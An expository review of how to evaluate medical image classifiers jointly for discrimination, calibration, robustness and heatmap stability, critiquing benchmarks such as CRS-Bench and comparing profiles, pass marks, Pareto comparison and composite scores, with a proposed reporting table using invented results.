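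Classifier A gets the same images right as before, but its confidence has risen from 95% to 99% in the larger group and from 70% to 90% in the smaller one. This matters if the hospital refers every image with a confidence below 80% to a doctor. It would then refer 200 of the clean images, including 60 of the 100 errors, but none of the noisy images, so it would miss all 100 errors there. The noise has probably inflated the logits without destroying the evidence, so a correction fitted on separate noisy images could restore the original confidence. The same correction would make A underconfident on clean images, so the hospital would also need a way to recognise noisy ones. The next step is to check whether the overconfidence also appears with other corruptions and on real images of poor quality.

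Classifier B has lost accuracy, but its confidence has fallen to match. Only 300 images still have a confidence of 95%, and 285 of those predictions are right. The referral rule would leave just 15 errors among the images that B handles, but it would send 700 to a doctor. The tester should ask radiologists to read a sample of the noisy images. If they can still make the diagnosis, training with degraded images may help; otherwise, the hospital should repeat the scan.

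Classifier C would pass any test of accuracy or calibration. Its heatmaps may have moved because the attribution method is unstable or because the network now relies on different evidence. To find out which, the tester can take the noisy image, cover the old and new hot spots in turn with realistic image content, and record the predicted probability each time. If covering the old hot spot still lowers the probability most, the new heatmap is misleading and another attribution method may do better. If covering the new hot spot lowers it most, the network probably now relies on different evidence. That may be harmless if the new hot spot shows another part of the same disease, but not if it shows a label printed by the scanner.

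### A joint benchmark of test-time adaptation

In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination, calibration and heatmaps together under test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed classifier using the unlabelled images it receives. This can help the classifier adjust to a new hospital's stain or scanner, but the classifier in use is then no longer the one the developers tested.

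The benchmark tests models on finding tumour in lymph nodes, with slides from five hospitals, and on distinguishing nine kinds of bowel tissue, with slides from a separate group of patients. It includes two convolutional networks, two transformers and Phikon-v2, a pathology foundation model. The 17 listed methods consist of 16 adaptation methods and a baseline without adaptation. Running each method with five or seven random seeds per network gave 2,958 runs, or 174 per method.

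For each image, Bahumanya and colleagues compared the heatmaps before and after adaptation, mainly using Integrated Gradients. Their Explanation Stability Index (ESI) is the average of six measures:

ESI = (SSIM + cosine similarity + (1 + ρ) / 2 + IoU + (1 − KL) + (1 − EMD)) / 6.

SSIM is structural similarity, ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, and IoU is the overlap between the hottest 20% of each heatmap. Cosine similarity is 1 when the values in the two heatmaps are in the same proportions. The last two terms treat each heatmap as a fixed amount of heat spread over the image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) compares the share of heat at each point, and the earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the heat must move to turn one map into the other. Both are scaled from 0 to 1 using fixed caps.

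An ESI of 1 means that the heatmap hasn't changed, but lower values are harder to interpret. For example, if the six terms are 0.80, 0.90, 0.80, 0.43, 0.85 and 0.95, the ESI is 0.79, even though the hottest regions share only 12 of their 20 cells. Unrelated heatmaps also score above zero. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, cosine similarity is about 0.75, the rescaled rank correlation is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.11. Their ESI would then be between 0.23 and 0.56, depending on the caps.

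The table shows average changes for the baseline and seven of the methods.

| Method | What it changes | AUROC | ECE | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| SICL | Confidence | 0.000 | −0.001 | 1.000 |
| LAME | Final predictions, so that similar images get similar ones | 0.000 | +0.027 | 1.000 |
| T3A | The template for each diagnosis in the final step | −0.134 | +0.199 | 1.000 |
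| RoTTA | The network, guided by a slowly updated copy | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.903 |
| CoTTA | The network, guided by a slowly updated copy | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| Tent | Parameters of the layers that rescale features | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.849 |
| BN-Adapt | Stored averages used to rescale features | −0.016 | +0.010 | 0.786 |

None of the 16 methods raised AUROC by more than 0.001 on average, so a hospital would have gained almost nothing from adapting these classifiers. Stronger adaptation changed the heatmaps more. Increasing Tent's updates from one to eight per batch lowered its ESI from 0.890 to 0.864, while changing the batch size had little effect. Heatmaps were also less stable on the harder bowel task, where CoTTA's ESI was 0.868, compared with 0.907 on the lymph nodes.

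Heatmaps changed much more in the convolutional networks (an average ESI of 0.806 for EfficientNet-B3 and 0.898 for ResNet-50) than in the other three (at least 0.997). However, Bahumanya and colleagues froze most layers of the transformers and the foundation model, so adaptation could change only a few. BN-Adapt had an ESI of 1.000 on all three, probably because such networks normally have no stored averages for it to replace. The results therefore don't show that transformers would have more stable heatmaps if adaptation could change as much of them as it can of convolutional networks.

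The main finding concerns 54 silent failures, runs in which AUROC changed by less than 0.02 but ECE rose by more than 0.05. Of these, 31 came from LAME and 20 from T3A. The heatmaps didn't change in any of those 51 runs, so someone monitoring only AUROC and heatmaps would have missed the failures. Bahumanya and colleagues conclude that explanation stability and calibration are separate properties that need separate tests.

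### Whether the benchmark shows that they are separate

The 51 failures are weak evidence for that conclusion because LAME and T3A leave the feature extractor frozen, so their heatmaps could hardly change, whatever happened to calibration. Bahumanya and colleagues acknowledge that perfect stability is partly expected for such methods.

T3A's perfect score suggests a problem with the measurement. Integrated Gradients explains the classifier's output, and T3A replaces the templates that produce this output, so the heatmaps should have changed at least slightly, especially as AUROC fell by 0.134. The benchmark apparently calculated the heatmaps from the original network, without the new templates. If so, they did not explain the adapted classifier's predictions. Teams using a method like T3A should calculate heatmaps from the complete adapted classifier.

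The statistical analysis has a similar problem. After adjusting for the change in AUROC, Bahumanya and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.089 between ESI and the change in ECE, but they included runs in which the heatmaps could change little or not at all. A fairer test would use only the 1,092 runs (37% of the total) that remain after excluding the baseline, the three methods with frozen features and the three mostly frozen networks.

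Methods that did change the heatmaps provide better support. Tent changed EfficientNet-B3's heatmaps as much as BN-Adapt did, with ESIs of 0.482 and 0.479, which may be no better than chance. Tent's average effect on AUROC and ECE across all networks was close to zero. Increases and decreases in ECE could cancel out in that average, but methods other than LAME and T3A produced only three silent failures, so large hidden increases must have been rare. Heatmaps can evidently change a lot without much effect on calibration.

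The ranking of methods also depends partly on the attribution method. Rankings based on Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.56 with those based on Grad-CAM and at 0.59 with those based on Grad-CAM++. These correlations may overstate the agreement, because methods that never change the heatmap rank highest with any attribution method.

Bahumanya and colleagues suggest logging the ESI after deployment, which needs no labels, and responding to a fall with a review, recalibration or a return to the original classifier. This is a sensible way to detect changes in the network, but a steady ESI does not show that the network's probabilities are reliable.

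### How calibration can affect a heatmap

Temperature scaling can greatly change a classifier's ECE without making its Grad-CAM heatmaps any more or less stable. Grad-CAM and LayerCAM usually explain a diagnosis's logit, and dividing that logit by a temperature of 2 halves every gradient. LayerCAM scores of 2.4 and 0, for example, become 1.2 and 0. After the scores are scaled from 0 to 1, the heatmap is exactly the same as before.

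The properties can still change together, because noise alters the features the network uses to calculate both its probabilities and its gradients. Calibration also directly affects some attribution methods. LIME and SHAP cover parts of an image and score each region by how the probability changes. If the probabilities for partly covered images are wrong, the scores will be wrong too.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out the effect on the importance of a set of regions across a whole dataset. They measured it by how much the log loss improves when the network sees those regions. The result is

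apparent importance = baseline bias + information about the diagnosis − calibration error,

where the calibration error is the one for images that show only those regions. The baseline bias is the same for every set. Suppose the upper and lower lung both carry 0.30 units of information, but the calibration error is 0.02 when only the upper lung is visible and 0.15 when only the lower lung is. Leaving out the bias, their apparent importance is 0.28 and 0.15. The lower lung looks about half as important, although it is just as informative.

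For individual heatmaps, Decker and colleagues derive only an upper limit on the error, and it is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence, the limit on the mean squared error is at least 4.9, but Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, lie between −1 and 1 when they explain a probability, so their squared error can never exceed 4.

Decker and colleagues tested four networks on ordinary photographs and found that calibration on complete images was a poor predictor of calibration on partly covered ones. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced the largest calibration error on covered images from 0.418 to 0.181 for a ResNet50, but raised it from 0.262 to 0.306 for a vision transformer. Their method, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each level of covering and reduced both errors to about 0.01.

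ReCalX also reduced the heatmaps' average sensitivity to small changes in the image, by 3% to 23% across all 24 combinations of network, attribution method and type of covering. Part of this could be an artefact, because a temperature above 1 shrinks the changes in probability and so can shrink the heatmap scores. Dividing each change in the heatmap by the size of the original heatmap would avoid this. A test on tabular data supports a real improvement. On one dataset, removing the three features that ReCalX ranked highest and retraining the network raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% when the features were chosen by the original ranking.

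*Calibrate to Interpret*, an earlier study by Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), found that the benefit of recalibration depends on the attribution method. It considerably improved the stability of Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest mask that lowers the predicted probability, but made little difference to the stability of most other methods. Preliminary tests with Grad-CAM showed little effect, as expected from the temperature calculation. The stability test used 150 small photographs, each with 40 slightly noisy versions.

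Neither study used medical images, so how much a hospital would gain is uncertain. A team that uses LIME or SHAP can find out by running the joint protocol before and after recalibration, and should include partly covered images in the calibration test. A team that uses Grad-CAM on logits has no reason to expect temperature scaling to make its heatmaps more stable.

### How few studies measure all four

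Very few studies measure discrimination, calibration, robustness and explanation stability on the same medical images. *CRS-Bench* and a few other studies come close.

*PredatorNet* (Deenadayalan and Shantharajah, 2026) reports a figure for each property on brain MRI from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. Its classifier had an accuracy of 96.6%, a calibration reliability of 0.991 and an explanation stability of 1.0000. On MRI from another collection, accuracy fell to 71.2%, but the paper doesn't report calibration or stability for those images. The perfect stability score is suspicious. It is the IoU of 7 × 7 importance maps before and after a small change to the image, and it would be 1 for every patient if all 49 cells were above the cut-off. The paper is also inconsistent, because its comparison with other networks lists an accuracy of 75.2% for the same classifier. It is hard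 to conclude anything from these numbers about how the four properties relate.

Shakir and colleagues provide more credible figures, but not from one joint test. When they tested their skin classifier on smartphone photographs instead of dermatoscope images, its AUROC fell only from 0.926 to 0.880, while ECE rose from 6.1% to 21.1%. Recalibrating on dermatoscope images reduced the ECE on smartphone photographs to 11.6% but hardly improved the Brier score (0.546 to 0.542). Confidence also became worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, with its AUROC falling from 0.818 to 0.695. These results are averages over five trained versions of the classifier, whereas the stability results come from a separate audit of one version with only 16 images per set, so we can't tell from them whether heatmaps moved on the images with misplaced confidence.

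Other studies leave out part of the comparison. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* (2026) combines noise tests with several checks of its heatmaps, but its validation framework has no calibration test. Asare compared accuracy, calibration and heatmaps and added external data. Together, these showed that one network probably relied on a shortcut. A third of its heatmap energy lay on the image border, and its features predicted which collection an image came from with 86.4% accuracy.

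*Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* (Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy, calibration and the position of heatmaps on the same 750 X-rays, but did not measure stability under noise. The heatmap results come from the 384 X-rays that showed a tumour.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Grad-CAM heatmaps that reach the tumour | Average IoU with tumour |
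|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 83.3% | 0.146 | 77.9% | 0.091 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 83.3% | 0.147 | 79.4% | 0.092 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.9% | 0.105 | 23.7% | 0.071 |

ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most accurate and had the lowest ECE, but its heatmaps reached the tumour far less often. This is partly because a heatmap counts as reaching the tumour if a single pixel inside the tumour has at least half the heatmap's maximum value, which favours broad heatmaps. The difference in IoU is much smaller. The accuracy and calibration figures are also for a version of each classifier that used the patient's age and sex and the X-ray view, while the heatmaps are for a version that used only the image. A joint test has to use the same classifier output as well as the same images.

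## Combining the results into a profile or a single score

Anyone choosing among the three bone tumour classifiers has to decide how much each property matters. There are four common ways to do this:

- A profile lists the result for every property without a total and leaves the judgement to the reader.
- Pass marks reject any classifier that misses the minimum on any property.
- A weighted average puts the results on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up.
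- Pareto comparison rejects a classifier only if another is no worse on every property and better on at least one.

### One set of results, four verdicts

The table shows four invented classifiers. Overlap is the IoU of the hottest regions before and after adding noise.

| Classifier | AUROC | ECE | AUROC points lost to noise | Heatmap overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.60 |
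| B | 0.90 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Pass mark | at least 0.90 | at most 0.05 | at most 5 | at least 0.50 |

The winner depends on the method:

| Method | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Profile | C for telling patients their risk, A for sorting noisy bedside images |
| Pass marks | B |
| Average with equal weights | A |
| Pareto comparison | A, B and C all remain |

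The average uses columns rescaled so that the worst classifier gets 0 and the best gets 1. A scores 0.76, C 0.69, B 0.51 and D 0. Raising the weight of calibration from 25% to 40%, and splitting the rest equally among the other columns, puts C ahead of A by 0.75 to 0.72.

Removing D, which nobody would choose, also changes the winner, with C then scoring 0.60 and A 0.58. A's ECE of 0.10 was in the middle of the range when D was included, but is the worst without it. A developer could therefore help a favoured classifier by adding a poor one to the comparison. Scaling between limits fixed in advance prevents this.

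With pass marks, a strength on one measure can't make up for a weakness on another, so B wins without being the best on any measure. Pass marks can also be arbitrary near the limit, as when C fails by a single point. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing the whole confidence interval with the pass mark.

Ather, Fatima and Oropeza Rodríguez (2026), in *A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage*, set a pass mark requiring their classifier to miss fewer than 15% of severe cases. On 300 test images of severely restricted blood flow, it missed 10.3%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 14%, which is a clear pass. In a later trial on new patients, it missed 15% of such cases, which is not below the limit. They describe the mark as an internal engineering check, not as proof of clinical safety.

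Pareto comparison needs no weights, but it often leaves too many candidates. When Steinle (2025) applied it to published test results for language models in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, it never eliminated more than 48% of the models. About half of the remaining models were not the best under any of 100 million random sets of weights. Pareto comparison also keeps a classifier with a much lower AUROC than its rival if the classifier's ECE is only 0.001 better. Sambyal and colleagues suggest ignoring differences in calibration error that don't exceed a minimum margin, which would help here too.

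### Trying many sets of weights

Steinle's alternative is to draw many random sets of weights, find the winner for each set, and count the wins. If every set of weights is equally likely, A wins 59.5% of the time in the example, C 39.3% and B 1.2%. B rarely wins, even though it is the only classifier that meets every pass mark, because very high scores on some properties raise a weighted average more than even scores across all of them. The user can also draw the weights so that the most important properties tend to get larger ones.

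Varying the weights in a combined score shows whether the choice of model depends on them, but not whether the chosen model is better. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, ranked nine networks by the plain average of eight measures and combined the best two. The same pair won under 96.8% of 5,000 random sets of weights, and leaving out any one measure didn't change the choice. The pair's calibration error for the worst-calibrated diagnosis was 36% lower than that of the best single network, but none of the eight improvements over that network was statistically significant.

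These results are compatible because all eight measures come from the same predictions on the same 4,049 cell images. A network that happens to do well on those images will probably do well on most of the measures, however they are weighted. Several of the measures also overlap, as accuracy does with F1 and the Brier score does with log loss.

### How CRS-Bench builds its score

*CRS-Bench*, which researchers at Vanderbilt University released in August 2026, combines Pareto comparison with a kind of average. It compares 15 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Six learned from general images, four from broad medical data and five from a single specialty. The team left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features.

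The three datasets contain 25,331 skin images with eight diagnoses, 3,662 retinal photographs with five grades of disease, and 191,229 chest X-rays from CheXpert with 14 labels. The team also tested the chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, which contains images from one other hospital. The team repeated everything with five random seeds, for a total of 17,575 runs. Two encoders built for chest X-rays have no retinal results, so their overall scores cover only two datasets.

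The benchmark measures four properties, which it calls axes:

- Discrimination is the average AUROC over the diagnoses.
- Calibration is ECE with 15 equal-width bins.
- Label efficiency is the share of its full AUROC that an encoder keeps, on average, when the classifier trains on 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the labels.
- Robustness is 1 minus the average of two relative losses of AUROC, the mean loss and the worst loss over five corruptions at three severities. For chest X-rays, the average includes the loss at the second hospital.

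The definition of label efficiency avoids counting discrimination twice. The team also tried the area under the curve of AUROC against the number of labels, but its rank correlation with ordinary AUROC was 0.986, so using it would in effect have doubled the weight of discrimination.

The Clinical Reliability Score (CRS) is

CRS = 0.60 × D + 0.25 × S + 0.15 × W.

D is the share of the other encoders that an encoder beats in a Pareto comparison. S measures how close the encoder comes to a perfect profile. If each axis runs from 0 to 1, S is 1 minus the average of (1 − value)² over the four axes. W is the encoder's lowest value on any axis.

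For the four properties in the invented example, the formula gives A a score of 0.50, C 0.44 and B 0.39. A's score combines a Pareto term (D) of 1/3, an S of 0.89 and a W of 0.50. The Pareto term has the largest weight, but it is the same for A, B and C because each of them beats only classifier D.

The team fixed the limits of each axis and the list of rivals, so a new encoder can't change the published scores. This solves the problem classifier D caused earlier. When it instead recalculated the limits after adding encoders to a smaller group, the team found that existing scores moved by 0.053 on average and up to 0.167.

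### What CRS-Bench found

The table shows six of the encoders, with their ranks among the 15 in brackets.

| Encoder | Training images | AUROC | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanDerm | Skin | 0.871 (4) | 0.703 (1) |
| MedSigLIP | Broad medical | 0.908 (2) | 0.701 (2) |
| MedGemma | Broad medical | 0.909 (1) | 0.645 (3) |
| BiomedCLIP | Broad medical | 0.873 (3) | 0.424 (4) |
| CheXzero | Chest X-rays | 0.837 (11) | 0.398 (5) |
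| DINOv2 | General | 0.857 (6) | 0.266 (9) |

Ranking the fifteen encoders by CRS instead of AUROC reverses the order of 21 of the 105 pairs, or one in five, and changes an encoder's rank by 1.87 places on average.

PanDerm, MedSigLIP and MedGemma form a leading group without a clear winner. In 10,000 bootstrap samples, PanDerm came first in 66% and MedSigLIP in 34%, and the three models always took the top three places. The bootstrap resampled the five training seeds rather than the patients, so retraining would probably not change the leading group, but a new set of patients might.

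The overall ranking also hides large differences between specialties. PanDerm has the highest CRS, but its AUROC on chest X-rays is only 0.733, compared with 0.816 for MedSigLIP. For a radiology department, the chest X-ray results are more useful than the overall score.

Recalibration reduced ECE by 54% to 77% in six tests and left AUROC almost unchanged. On retinal photographs, for example, DINOv2's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.034.

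Corruption often damaged AUROC and calibration by different amounts. Across the 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the two losses had a correlation of 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. On skin images, MedGemma still separated the diagnoses well under corruption, but its ECE rose by 0.113. The robustness axis counts only AUROC, so this rise doesn't lower MedGemma's CRS.

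### Testing the score

None of the four axes covers explanations, so an encoder whose heatmaps change a lot with very little noise could still rank first. The score therefore can't support a decision to show heatmaps to doctors.

The team chose the weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 instead of deriving them from the harms of wrong decisions, and says so. It tried 500 random sets of these weights and 500 of the axis weights, and the top three never changed. This is good evidence that the leading group doesn't depend on the exact weights. Varying the axis weights is a limited test, though, because they affect only S, which makes up a quarter of the score. Neither test shows how much extra ECE a patient should accept in return for a higher AUROC, which depends on the disease and the treatment.

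The large weight on Pareto comparison can also produce odd results. Suppose an encoder came first on discrimination, label efficiency and robustness but last on calibration, even by a small margin. It would beat no other encoder in a Pareto comparison, so D would be 0. W would also be 0, and S would be 0.75. Its CRS would be 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19, lower than the scores of at least ten of the 15 encoders. Yet the team found that poor calibration is often easy to correct. The score appears to use ECE before recalibration, so an encoder can lose much of its score for a fault that a developer could fix in seconds.

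CRS, which summarises reliability, predicted performance on another dataset much less well than AUROC on CheXpert did. After the team removed the MIMIC-CXR results from CRS, the remaining score had a rank correlation of 0.529 with AUROC on MIMIC-CXR. The rank correlation between AUROC on CheXpert and AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.864.

The team replies that AUROC had an advantage in this test because it was predicting the same measure on closely related images. It presents CRS as a summary of a declared set of tests, not as a forecast for new tasks. That is fair, and a better test would check whether CRS predicts net benefit or calibration at the second hospital. But CRS also did poorly in another of the team's checks, where AUROC had no such advantage. When the team calculated CRS from two of the datasets, its correlation with the ranking on the third was 0.550 for skin, 0.709 for retinas and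 0.271 for chest X-rays, and it never identified the top-ranked model. A hospital with a different kind of image should therefore not rely on the published ranking.

The ranking also changed after the team fine-tuned the encoders. The top three kept their places, but BiomedCLIP fell from fourth to thirteenth and LLaVA-Med rose from eleventh to fourth.

### When multiplying hides a property

Some researchers multiply the results, so that a very poor value on any property pulls down the total. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, a benchmark of eight pathology models that is unrelated to the model of the same name, uses

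index = AUROC × (1 − ECE after temperature scaling) × (AUROC elsewhere / AUROC at home).

For a single pair of datasets, the internal AUROC cancels out, leaving the external AUROC multiplied by the calibration term. Koyun averages over several datasets, so the cancellation isn't exact, but the results fit this explanation. The index's ranking had an agreement of 0.79 with the ranking by external AUROC and 0.29 with the ranking by internal AUROC, where 1 means the same order.

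CLIP, a general-purpose model, had the lowest AUROC on five of the six datasets but came fourth on the index. UNI, a pathology model, had an AUROC of 0.954 on data from the original hospital but came last because its AUROC on data from elsewhere was 0.49. In the tests on data from elsewhere, the diagnosis differed as well as the hospital, for example changing from tumours in lymph nodes to types of bowel polyp, so nearly every model did little better than guessing. When Koyun kept the diagnosis the same and changed only the hospital, the index agreed much better with each of its parts. Koyun explains these weaknesses, publishes the parts alongside the index, and recommends the index only for shortlisting.

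### What readers cannot recover from a total

An early composite for breast ultrasound combined a heatmap with a test of the prediction. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Channel Reliable Breast Ultrasound Image Classification Based on Explainable Attribution*, scored each prediction as

reliability = μ × heatmap score + (1 − μ) × prediction score.

The heatmap score measures how well the hottest regions match the lesion and the tissue around it. The prediction score depends on how often the classifier gives the same answer to altered versions of the image. For all three networks, the combined score was closer to the actual accuracy than the network's confidence was.

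Lei and colleagues don't state the value of μ, so a reader can't recalculate the score. Even with μ at 0.5, a score of 0.85 could mean 0.95 for the heatmap and 0.75 for the prediction, or the reverse. The vision transformer had the highest F1 score of the three networks (0.890) but the lowest reliability (0.853). Its heatmaps may have been in the wrong place or its predictions less consistent, and each fault would need a different remedy. The formula as printed also gives a higher prediction score when the answers disagree. This is probably a misprint, but the paper gives no separate results that could confirm it.

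Ather and colleagues report a "composite robustness score" of 0.958 in their diabetic foot study without giving a formula. The same table lists an accuracy of 0.965 in cross-validation, an accuracy of 0.941 under noise, blur and changes in brightness, and an ECE of 0.032. The average of 0.965, 0.941 and 1 − 0.032 is 0.958, so this may be the formula, though the match could be a coincidence. If it is the formula, only a third of the score measures robustness, and the score would still be 0.91 if accuracy on degraded images fell to 0.80. Readers also can't tell which kind of degradation did the most harm, how severe it was, or whether calibration got worse.

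A total score can be uninformative even when its formula is published. Deenadayalan and Shantharajah give their Alzheimer's classifier a Clinical Trust Score of 0.949. Four measures of classification performance make up 75% of the weight, and stability on unfamiliar data makes up 5%. The classifier scored only 0.281 on stability, but a zero would have lowered the total by just 0.014. Publishing the formula does let readers check the sum, and the published values give 0.942 instead of 0.949.

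*MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a study of uncertainty in medical decision support, cautions against summarising uncertainty in a single composite score. Its method improved calibration but not the choice of which cases to refer, and a composite score would hide that difference. The Explanation Stability Index covers only one property, but it can also hide differences because it averages six measures of heatmap change. In *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, Ahmad, Ben Ammar and Ibrahim (2026) propose an index that would also include fairness, but they call it purely theoretical.

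A composite score can help reduce a long list of candidates to a few. For the final decision, pass marks based on harm are better, used together with the full profile. They also work when a hospital is judging only one classifier, whereas Pareto comparison requires at least two.

### A reporting table for reviewers

The table below shows such a profile on one page and could accompany the official reporting guidelines. It uses invented results for the collapsed-lung classifier from the planning example. Ranges are 95% intervals.

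| Entry | Clean images | Moderate noise | Second hospital | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (with a collapsed lung) | 2,000 (200) | 2,000 (200) | 1,500 (90) | – | – |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | None | – |
| Sensitivity | 93% (89–96%) | 80% (74–85%) | 90% (82–95%) | At least 90%; at most 5 points lost to noise | Unclear at both hospitals; fails under noise |
| Specificity | 80% | 78% | 80% | None | – |
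| Calibration intercept; slope | 0.0; 1.0 | 0.2; 0.7 | −0.5; 1.0 | None | – |
| ECE of the risk (expected by chance) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.03 (0.01) | Below 0.05 | Pass |
| Brier score (base rate for everyone) | 0.050 (0.090) | 0.066 (0.090) | 0.040 (0.056) | Below the base-rate score | Pass |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold (best default) | 0.073 (0) | 0.058 (0) | 0.033 (0) | Above the default | Pass |
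| Images whose label changed | – | 12% | – | None | – |
| Heatmap overlap, same patient (different patients) | – | 0.62 (0.30) | Not tested | At least 0.50 | Pass |

Authors should state above the table the classifier's version, any recalibration and the data used for it, the type and severity of the noise, the attribution method and its settings, and the date of the protocol. Others need these details to repeat the tests.

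The patient counts let a reviewer check the intervals. The interval for sensitivity is wide at the second hospital because only 90 patients there have a collapsed lung.

Most of the figures in brackets show what a useless classifier or chance alone would achieve. The disease is rarer at the second hospital, so giving every patient the base rate would produce a better Brier score there than at the first. The classifier's lower Brier score at the second hospital (0.040, compared with 0.050 at the first) therefore does not by itself show that it works better there.

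At the second hospital, the fall in the disease rate from 10% to 6% would by itself give a calibration intercept of about −0.55. The measured intercept is close to that, at −0.5, and the slope is 1.0, so a simple correction for prevalence should probably work.

**Changed labels.** The 12% is the share of images left out of the heatmap comparison.

A result passes if its whole interval meets the target, fails if its whole interval misses it, and is otherwise unclear. Sensitivity on clean images is unclear because its interval, 89% to 96%, includes values below the 90% target. Under noise, the classifier missed 28 patients it had detected on clean images and detected two it had missed. Sensitivity therefore fell by 13 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 18, so this result fails. The table omits intervals from the ECE, Brier score, net benefit and heatmap rows to save space, but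 a real report needs them.

Authors should keep "not tested" entries in the results table. An average over the available results would skip the missing tests, and readers wouldn't know, for example, that nobody had checked the heatmaps at a second hospital.

Its failure under noise matters more than the number of passes, because this classifier is meant for bedside X-rays, which are often noisy. The hospital could reject it, ask the developer to retrain it, or use it only on images that pass a quality check. Any composite score should appear below the table with its formula, weights and scaling limits, so that a reviewer can recalculate it from the entries.
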